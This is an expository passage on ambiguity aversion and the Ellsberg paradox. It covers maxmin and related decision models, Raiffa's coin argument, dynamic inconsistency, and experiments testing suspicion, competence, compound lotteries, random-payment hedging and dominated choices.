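Maxmin alone cannot describe people who seek ambiguity, as most Americans in the survey by Dimmock and colleagues did when one colour in ten won. If a person treats the ten colours alike, maxmin allows a matching probability of at most 10% for each, but the median was 17.5%. A common extension, α-maxmin, gives weight α to the lowest expected utility and 1 − α to the highest. Suppose the chance of any one colour ranges from 0 to 0.4 and α is 0.57. The matching probability is then about 17% when one colour wins and 77% when nine do, close to both medians in the survey. The extra parameter allows this fit but makes the set of priors harder to infer from choices.

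### Requiring every prior to agree

A set of priors can lead to indecision rather than caution. Under a rule proposed by the economist Truman Bewley, one bet is better than another only if it has the higher expected utility under every prior in the set. Red is likelier than black if the urn holds fewer than 30 black balls, and less likely if it holds more. Bet I therefore has the higher expected utility under some priors and bet II under others, so the person has no preference between them. This differs from indifference because an indifferent person would take bet I if its prize rose by a dollar, while someone following Bewley's rule would still be unable to compare the two.

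The same disagreement arises over bets III and IV. Both pay the same on yellow, so under each prior the yellow prize cancels out and only the comparison of red with black remains. Bewley's rule therefore satisfies the sure-thing principle, but it does not rank every pair of bets.

Since people sometimes have to choose anyway, Bewley also assumed inertia, meaning that they keep what they have unless an alternative is better under every prior. Someone who already held bet II would refuse to exchange it for bet I. The rule is therefore compatible with the usual answers but does not predict them. It does not explain why people who hold neither bet so often choose the known odds, or pay extra for them.

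### Why choices do not reveal the set

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem identifies a person's set of priors, assuming that the person judges each bet by its lowest expected utility. Without that assumption, very different sets can lead to the same choices.

Suppose a person's matching probability for either colour in the unknown urn is 0.40. One explanation is Ellsberg's rule with every mixture allowed, a best estimate of 1/2 and ρ = 0.8:

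0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.40.

Another description is pure maxmin with a chance of red between 0.4 and 0.6, so that the lowest chance is 0.4 for both red and black. It describes somebody who excludes lopsided urns and then assumes the worst, whereas the previous one describes somebody who considers any mixture possible but is fairly confident in an even one. No other bet on the colour of a single ball would distinguish them, because the two rules give every such bet the same value.

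Richer choices do not necessarily reveal which probabilities a person considers possible. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analyse an experiment in which people divided money among three possible outcomes, one with a known chance of 1/3 and two with unknown chances. If a person gives a weight of 1/2 to the lower of the two uncertain payoffs and 1/6 to the higher, their choices fit α-maxmin with α = 3/4 and every prior allowed. They fit pure maxmin equally well, with the chance of each uncertain outcome limited to between 1/6 and 1/2. A large ambiguity premium therefore does not show that a person has a wide range of probabilities in mind.

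The model is also hard to apply. Wakker (2008) points out in *Uncertainty* that people may welcome not having to name an exact probability, but they must instead name an exact set of distributions, which is harder. Each distribution is also either possible or impossible under the model, so it cannot represent a judgment that an urn with 50 red balls is plausible, one with 80 less so, and one with 100 barely worth considering.

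### Other theories that fit the same bets

Several theories explain Ellsberg's choices without starting from a set of priors. Schmeidler's earlier model, Choquet expected utility, uses one set of weights that need not add up as probabilities do. Red might have a weight of 1/3 and "black or yellow" a weight of 2/3, while black and yellow have only 1/6 each. The missing 1/3 reflects the person's doubt about how the 2/3 is divided between black and yellow. If "red or yellow" has a weight of 1/2, bets I to IV are worth 1/3, 1/6, 1/2 and 2/3, so the person makes the usual choices of I over II and IV over III. When such weights express aversion to ambiguity in Schmeidler's sense, the model is mathematically a special case of maxmin. The weights in this example match Ellsberg's rule with ρ = 1/2.

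The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, departs further from maxmin. The person assigns probabilities to the possible urns, calculates the expected utility of a bet for each urn, and applies a curved function to the results before averaging them. Suppose the 60 balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow, and the function is the square root:

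| | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| I: red | √(1/3) | 0.577 |
| II: black | ½√(2/3) + ½√0 | 0.408 |
| III: red or yellow | ½√(1/3) + ½√1 | 0.789 |
| IV: black or yellow | √(2/3) | 0.816 |

This person has a single probability distribution over the possible urns, and averaging over it gives each colour a chance of 1/3. The aversion comes entirely from the curve, which penalises bets whose chances of winning differ from one possible urn to another. Someone who combined the two stages into one set of probabilities, as one can with a compound lottery, would be indifferent between the bets in each pair. The model challenges the inference from Ellsberg's choices to a set of priors, because it produces the same choices from a single distribution.

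A third approach, which Wakker favours, is source-dependent weighting. People may think red has a chance of 1/2 in both the known and the unknown urn, yet treat that chance as worth 0.45 in the known urn and 0.40 in the unknown one, because they prefer some sources of uncertainty to others. The approach also applies to the three-colour urn if the balls are numbered from 1 to 90, with 1 to 30 red. Bets I and IV then depend only on the number drawn. Bets II and III also depend on the colours of balls 31 to 90, and a person may dislike relying on that second source. Wakker cites basketball fans who preferred betting on basketball to betting on known odds. A liking for a particular source explains this preference more easily than caution about missing information does.

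### Raiffa's coin

These theories describe the choices, but some critics doubt that the choices are rational. In 1961 Raiffa built an argument on the coin toss that Ellsberg's questions rule out. If the unknown urn holds k red balls out of 100, a bettor who lets a fair coin pick the colour wins with a chance of

½ · k/100 + ½ · (100 − k)/100 = ½,

whatever k is. A bettor who is free to choose the colour has no reason to pay for the known urn.

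Raiffa also used a coin toss to argue against the usual choices at the three-colour urn. Anyone who prefers I to II and IV to III should presumably prefer a coin toss between I and IV to a coin toss between II and III. But whichever colour is drawn, exactly one bet in each pair wins. Raiffa commented that "Something must give!", because both tosses offer an even chance of $100 and there is no reason to prefer either.

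Maxmin preferences violate the independence axiom. Bets II and III are worth 0 and 1/3 separately, but a coin toss between them is worth 1/2, because any change in the urn that lowers the chance of winning one raises the chance of winning the other by the same amount. Bets I and IV have known odds, so a toss between them is worth the average of their values, which is also 1/2. A maxmin chooser can therefore prefer I to II and IV to III while being indifferent between the two tosses.

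Tossing a coin is still good advice for anyone who may choose the colour, but it helps only if the bettor evaluates the whole plan before the toss. Once the coin has come up for red, the bettor holds an ordinary bet on red from the unknown urn and may again want to pay for the known one. Some people seem to use randomization to hedge. Dembo and colleagues cite an experiment in which measured ambiguity aversion fell by roughly half when the experimenters paid for one randomly selected choice.

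### Changing one's mind after new information

A more serious difficulty arises when people learn something between choosing a bet and seeing the result. Consider a maxmin chooser at the three-colour urn who allows every split of black and yellow, and who hears before the payout whether the ball is yellow. If the news is that it is not, the natural way to update is to revise each prior separately by the ordinary rules of probability. Let b be the chance of black under one of the priors. The revised chances are

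red: (1/3) / (1/3 + b), and black: b / (1/3 + b).

As b goes from 0 to 2/3, the chance of red falls from 1 to 1/3 and the chance of black rises from 0 to 2/3. The lowest chance of winning is therefore 1/3 for a bet on red and 0 for a bet on black.

| | III: red or yellow | IV: black or yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Before any news | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Ball is not yellow | 1/3 | 0 |
| Ball is yellow | 1 | 1 |

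The chooser starts out preferring IV but switches to III on learning that the ball is not yellow. If the ball is yellow, the bets are equally good. The chooser can foresee this, and so prefers IV now while knowing that III will seem at least as good once they learn whether or not the ball is yellow.

This conflicts with the reasoning of Savage's businessman, who buys without waiting for the election result. In *On rereading Savage*, Pawitan and Lee (2021) observe that the businessman compares only two acts, buying and not buying, whereas the formal sure-thing principle concerns four. The urn example connects the businessman's rule to the formal principle, since a person who breaks the principle over four bets can end up breaking the rule over two.

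The reversal can cost money. Suppose the chooser holds bet III, pays $1 to exchange it for IV, and then learns whether the ball is yellow. If it is, IV pays $100, as III would have done. If it is not, the chooser pays another $1 to change back. Either way, the chooser ends up with what bet III would have paid, less the $1 or $2 spent on exchanges. A chooser who foresaw this would prefer not to learn whether the ball is yellow, and might pay to avoid finding out.

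A defender can reply that the chooser has a reason to change their mind. At first, "black or yellow" has a known chance of 2/3. Once yellow is excluded, the bet depends on black alone, whose chance is unknown, so somebody who cares about knowing the odds should value it differently. This explains the reversal, which still leaves the chooser worse off. They could avoid that by settling on IV and ignoring the news, but their choice between red and black would then depend on what a yellow ball would have paid, even though they know the ball is not yellow. According to Machina and Siniscalchi, however one defines preferences after new information, they will sometimes conflict with the original plan.

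Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argued that accepting Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs and to aversion to information, which most economists would call absurd. They also denied that a set of priors is a belief in the usual sense, because the theory has no useful account of how it should change with evidence. They suggested instead that people have learned to avoid bets whose odds somebody else can manipulate, and misapply this habit in the laboratory. People also prefer known odds when they choose the winning colour themselves and have no reason to fear a rigged urn. This is evidence against deliberate suspicion as the explanation, but a habit could persist where it serves no purpose.

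The criticism appeared with several replies in a special issue of *Economics and Philosophy* (2009). Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agreed that the existing models had not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational. He proposed that a rational person should seek robust choices, which hold up well across the reasonable priors, instead of avoiding ambiguity as such. Which choices are robust depends on the options available, so he thought such a person could legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. Another reply argued that people may find it appealing on reflection to take ambiguity into account, and that the models can help explain economic behaviour even if they are no guide to rational choice. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *Rejoinder*, still credited Bewley, Gilboa and Schmeidler with exposing a weakness in the Bayesian approach, which does not explain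 what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one.

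## Experiments that test the explanations

A set of priors is one explanation for why people avoid unknown odds. Al-Najjar and Weinstein attributed it to a habit of avoiding bets that somebody else can manipulate. Others have pointed to embarrassment, ignorance of the subject, or difficulty with multi-stage gambles. Experimenters can distinguish between these explanations by changing one feature of Ellsberg's bets and checking whether the preference for known odds persists.

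### Suspicion and embarrassment

An experimenter who fills an urn knows, or could know, what is in it. Chen (2024) argues in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?* that subjects may therefore treat the unknown urn like an offer from a better-informed seller, which people are usually wise to refuse.

Chen had participants fill one another's urns to remove the informed party. Each participant sent one of two symbols to everybody else's urn, which did not affect their own winnings. They then bet on either the symbol drawn from their own urn or the toss of a fair coin, and won €4 if they were right. Nobody knew the mix, so the urn bet was still ambiguous, but more participants bet on the urn than on the coin. In an earlier version with 418 participants and no reward for the choice, the ambiguous bets were more popular in 14 of 16 sessions.

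Chen concludes that very few people are ambiguity averse enough to matter economically, but concedes that some may have thought the urn offered better odds. Participants could choose their symbol, and they tended to bet on the one they believed was more common. Someone who expects 60% of the others to send a heart may prefer the urn despite disliking ambiguity.

Other experiments without an informed opponent have produced conflicting results. Oechssler and Roomets let balls bounce down a sloping board and filled their urn according to how many landed in each bag. Volunteers had hammered nails into the board without knowing its purpose. Aversion was about as common as with ordinary urns. In 2020, Li, Turmunkh and Wakker had fellow subjects determine the contents and found no aversion. Suspicion of the experimenter cannot explain this difference. People may feel better able to guess what other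 people will do than where a ball will land.

A bettor may also worry about how the choice will look afterwards. Curley, Yates and Abrams found in 1986 that subjects avoided the ambiguous urn more when other people would see its contents. In 2008 Trautmann, Vieider and Wakker used two DVDs as prizes and let subjects keep secret which one they preferred. Nobody else could then tell who had won, and ambiguity aversion disappeared. Embarrassment in front of others is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, because about half of the Americans surveyed by Dimmock and colleagues avoided the unknown box while answering over the internet.

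### Competence

In *Preference and Belief* (1991), Heath and Tversky proposed that people like to bet on their own judgement when they feel knowledgeable, but not otherwise. In one study, participants predicted the results of American football games over five weeks and rated how much they knew about each game. They then chose between betting on the team they had picked and betting on a lottery that they thought gave them the same chance of winning. Those who felt they knew the game well preferred to bet on their team. Across the experiments, people paid a significant premium to bet on their own judgement.

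A fan's estimate of 70% is vaguer than a lottery's 70%, so anyone who disliked vague probabilities as such should have chosen the lottery. Heath and Tversky explain the result by credit and blame. A knowledgeable fan can take credit for a correct prediction, while someone who bets on an unfamiliar game looks lucky if they win and ignorant if they lose. On this account, people avoid the unknown urn because they lack relevant knowledge, and they accept imprecise odds when they feel competent.

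The comparison assumes that people report their confidence accurately. A fan who says 70% but believes 80% may prefer the football bet just because they think it is more likely to win.

### Trouble with compound lotteries

Some theorists treat the unknown urn as a compound lottery, in which one draw settles the number of red balls and a second settles the bet. If every mix from 0 to 100 red balls is equally likely, the overall chance of drawing red is 1/2. A bettor who fails to combine the stages may value this bet less than one with a known 1/2 chance. Ambiguity aversion would then result from difficulty with compound lotteries, and would arguably be a mistake.

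Testing this idea requires a third urn, whose mix depends on a draw with known odds. Yates and Zukowski (1976), in *Characterization of ambiguity in decision making*, compared such an urn with a known and an unknown one, and subjects tended to rank it between the two. In 2007 Yoram Halevy added a fourth urn, which had an even chance of being entirely red or entirely black. Someone who correctly combines the odds from both stages should value the third and fourth urns the same as the known urn. If they also dislike ambiguity, they should value only the unknown urn less.

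In Halevy's experiment, subjects who were indifferent to ambiguity generally combined the stages of a compound lottery correctly, while those who were not indifferent almost always failed to. Halevy suggested that this failure was "the underlying factor of the Ellsberg paradox", although no single theory fitted all the subjects.

In 2015 Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido compared engineering students with students in other fields and found a much weaker association than Halevy had, especially among the more quantitatively trained. Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti reported a starker contrast in *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion* (2023), which compared 125 university students with 84 professionals at an international congress of actuaries. Both groups priced bets on the colour of a card drawn from various decks, and chose the winning colour themselves. The table shows how much more, on average, each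 group valued a bet on a deck with equal numbers of red and black cards than a bet on each of the other decks.

| Alternative deck | Actuaries | Students |
|---|---|---|
| All red or all black, with an even chance of each | −1% | 1% |
| 25% or 75% red, with an even chance of each | 2% | 14% |
| All red or all black, with unknown chances | 12% | 13% |
| 25% or 75% red, with unknown chances | 11% | 18% |
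| Any mix of red and black | 19% | 19% |

(Premiums are a percentage of the value of whichever bet the subject preferred.)

The most informative comparison involves the decks of a single colour. Neither group wanted a premium for such a deck when red and black were known to be equally likely, but both wanted a premium of 12% to 13% when the chances were unknown. The colour of the deck determines the colour of the card, so only one stage of uncertainty matters in both cases. Difficulty combining stages therefore cannot explain the difference.

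The actuaries disliked a deck of unknown mix as much as the students did, but they minded the two-stage compound lottery much less. The premiums for these two decks correlated at 0.48 among students and 0.11 among actuaries. Aydogan and colleagues conclude that a specific response to unknown probabilities is the main driver of ambiguity aversion in both groups, and that complexity adds to it among students. The actuaries were also older and had more formal education, so their skill with probabilities may not be the only reason for the contrast. Even so, their answers show that people can handle compound lotteries well and still dislike unknown odds.

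### Hedging through random payment

Experimenters often ask participants to make several choices and then pay them for one picked at random. This can hide the preference the experimenters are trying to measure. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, tested for this problem using bags of two chips. The known bag held one red and one blue chip, while the unknown bag could hold any combination of the two colours. A win paid €10 from the known bag and €10.20 from the unknown one.

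Suppose a subject chooses the unknown bag for both a bet on red and a bet on blue, and a die decides which bet counts. Exactly one of the two bets will win, so the die, like Raiffa's coin, gives the subject an even chance of €10.20, whatever the bag holds. Choosing the known bag twice gives an even chance of only €10. Even an ambiguity-averse subject who views the two bets as a package should therefore choose the unknown bag both times.

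When subjects chose a colour to bet on and then made a single choice of bag that was certain to count, 50% took the bag with the known mix of colours. When they chose a bag for each colour and a die roll selected which bet counted, only 25% to 29% took the known bag for both. Whether the die was rolled before the choices or after the chips were drawn made no significant difference.

Random answers would also cut the figure from 50% to 25%, but they would make every combination of bags equally common, and the most common choice was the unknown bag both times. Baillon and colleagues infer that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects used the random payment as a hedge. In a smaller follow-up, which the pandemic cut short, the drop was only 11 percentage points and may have been due to chance.

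Experiments with random payment may therefore understate how common ambiguity aversion is. The single-choice result is further evidence against deliberate suspicion, because subjects picked their own colour and half of them still gave up 20 cents of the prize for known odds.

### Choices that sets of priors cannot explain

A bet is dominated if another bet offers a better chance of winning regardless of what the urn contains. Under the standard theories, including maxmin and the smooth model, nobody should choose a dominated bet. Two experiments tested whether people avoid such bets.

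*An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment with a known urn of 49 white and 51 red balls and an unknown urn of 100 green and yellow balls. Subjects could bet on white, green or yellow, and won $10 if a ball of that colour was drawn. Before the bet took effect, they would see two balls drawn from the unknown urn, with the first put back before the second draw. They had to state in advance how they would bet after each possible pair of colours.

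The most common plan, which 13 of the 27 subjects chose, was to bet on green after two greens, on yellow after two yellows, and on white after one of each. It seems sensible, because a mixed sample gives no reason to favour either colour. But a subject can do better by betting on green if green came first and on yellow if yellow came first. Let g be the share of green balls. Each order of a mixed pair has a chance of g(1 − g), so the chances of seeing a mixed pair and then winning are

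white: 2g(1 − g) × 0.49; first colour drawn: g(1 − g) × [g + (1 − g)] = 2g(1 − g) × 0.50.

The second is larger for every mix that contains both colours. Of the 27 subjects, 18 chose a dominated plan (67%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 83%), whereas the standard theories predict that nobody would choose one.

Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, used a simpler bet with a larger sample, 708 Americans who took part online. An urn holds red and blue balls, and the bettor wins $3 if two balls drawn from it have the same colour. The first ball goes back before the second draw. If the share of red balls is p, the chance of winning is

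p² + (1 − p)² = 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)².

The chance that two balls drawn with replacement have the same color is 1/2 for an urn with an even mix and higher for any other mix, such as 0.52 for an urn with 60% red balls. The unknown urn therefore offers odds at least as good as the even urn's, yet subjects valued it less.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| One ball, known urn | 1/2 | $1.18 |
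| Two balls, known urn | 1/2 | $1.10 |
| Two balls, unknown urn | At least 1/2 | $1.01 |

In this experiment, about 45% of subjects valued two draws from the known urn above two draws from the unknown urn, and about 55% valued a single draw from the known urn above two draws from the unknown urn. An earlier version, Jabarian and Lazarus (2022), gives only the 55% figure, while the 2023 version gives both. The 45% figure is better evidence of ambiguity aversion because both bets involve two draws. The 55% figure also includes any dislike of two-ball bets, which subjects marked down by eight cents even when they knew the odds.

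### Were the subjects confused?

Subjects may choose a dominated bet by mistake if they do not see that it is dominated. In the experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues, seeing this requires noticing that the order of a mixed pair can serve as a fair coin. The mistake also makes little difference, since betting on white after both mixed pairs lowers the overall chance of winning by at most half a percentage point.

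Kuzmics and colleagues reply that the subjects seem to have understood the task much as they would Ellsberg's. Of the 17 who planned to bet on white after either mixed pair, 15 said they would also have chosen white without any sample, compared with only 2 of the 9 whose plans fitted subjective expected utility. This suggests a common motive, but does not show that the 17 had noticed the better plan. According to Jabarian and Lazarus, dominated choices became less common in an earlier version of the experiment after subjects watched explanatory videos.

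Jabarian and Lazarus tested for confusion directly. They told 179 of their subjects more about the unknown urn and asked them to value the two-ball bet again. The average value was $0.99 when the urn held 40 to 60 red balls, $1.32 when it held 60 to 100, and $2.08 when it held 95 to 100. Most subjects therefore recognised that a lopsided urn is better. But these 179 subjects preferred known odds in the main bet as strongly as everyone else.

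These answers are not conclusive. It is easier to see that an urn with at least 95 red balls will probably yield two reds than to see that an urn of unknown mix cannot be worse than an evenly split one. Subjects also misjudged other bets. On average, they valued a bet on three matching balls from the known urn at $0.98, although its chance of winning is 1/4 and its expected value is $0.75.

Jabarian and Lazarus also could not rule out that people imagined a new unknown urn for the second draw, since subjects put almost the same value on a bet that did use two separate urns. That belief would remove most of the unknown urn's apparent advantage, but would not make it worse than the known urn.

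If confusion explains the dominated choices, it may also explain some of the choices in Ellsberg's own bets that are usually read as ambiguity aversion. Subjects who marked down the two-ball bet most also tended to mark down the ordinary unknown urn and a compound lottery, with correlations of about 0.9 or higher. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because each markdown is measured from the value of the same one-ball bet.

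### Fifty choices from each person

A few bets can refute a theory without showing which alternative describes a person best. Dembo and colleagues ran a broader test, in which 154 people each made 50 choices. In each round, subjects divided a budget among three assets, each of which paid out in a different state, and they knew the probability of only one state. Prices changed from round to round. A comparison group of 168 people did the same task knowing that all three states were equally likely.

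Their method detects contradictions between choices. Suppose someone spends $100 on portfolio A when B would have cost $95, and later spends $100 on B when A would have cost $92. The first choice implies a preference for A over B, and the second implies the reverse. The consistency score is the largest fraction of the budgets at which all such contradictions disappear, which is 0.95 in this example. The person has in effect wasted up to 5% of the budget. A score of 1 means perfect consistency. Dembo and colleagues calculated further scores from how far the budgets must shrink before the choices fit a particular theory.

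People facing unknown odds chose about as consistently as those facing known odds, and their choices came about as close to expected utility. Only 20 of the 154 participants made choices perfectly consistent with any stable preference, and nobody's choices perfectly fitted expected utility with equal chances for the three states. Some departures from Savage's theory are therefore ordinary inconsistency, and a study that fits only models of ambiguity could mistake this for an attitude to unknown odds.

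Dembo and colleagues then compared how well two explanations fitted each subject. The first was the α-maxmin model, which weights the worst and best cases. The second was a single prior that gives all three states equal chances, without assuming that the subject maximises expected utility. The α-maxmin model fitted 42.9% of subjects better, the single prior fitted 44.8% better, and the two tied for the rest. The best-fitting weights on the worst case were mostly just above one half, which indicates mild ambiguity aversion.

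The experimenters paid subjects for one randomly chosen round, but hedging across rounds would have been hard because subjects did not know the upcoming prices. Under expected utility, 29% of subjects scored above 0.9, and using whichever of the two models fitted each person better raised that share to 50%. For the other half, neither model could explain the choices without shrinking the budgets by at least a tenth.
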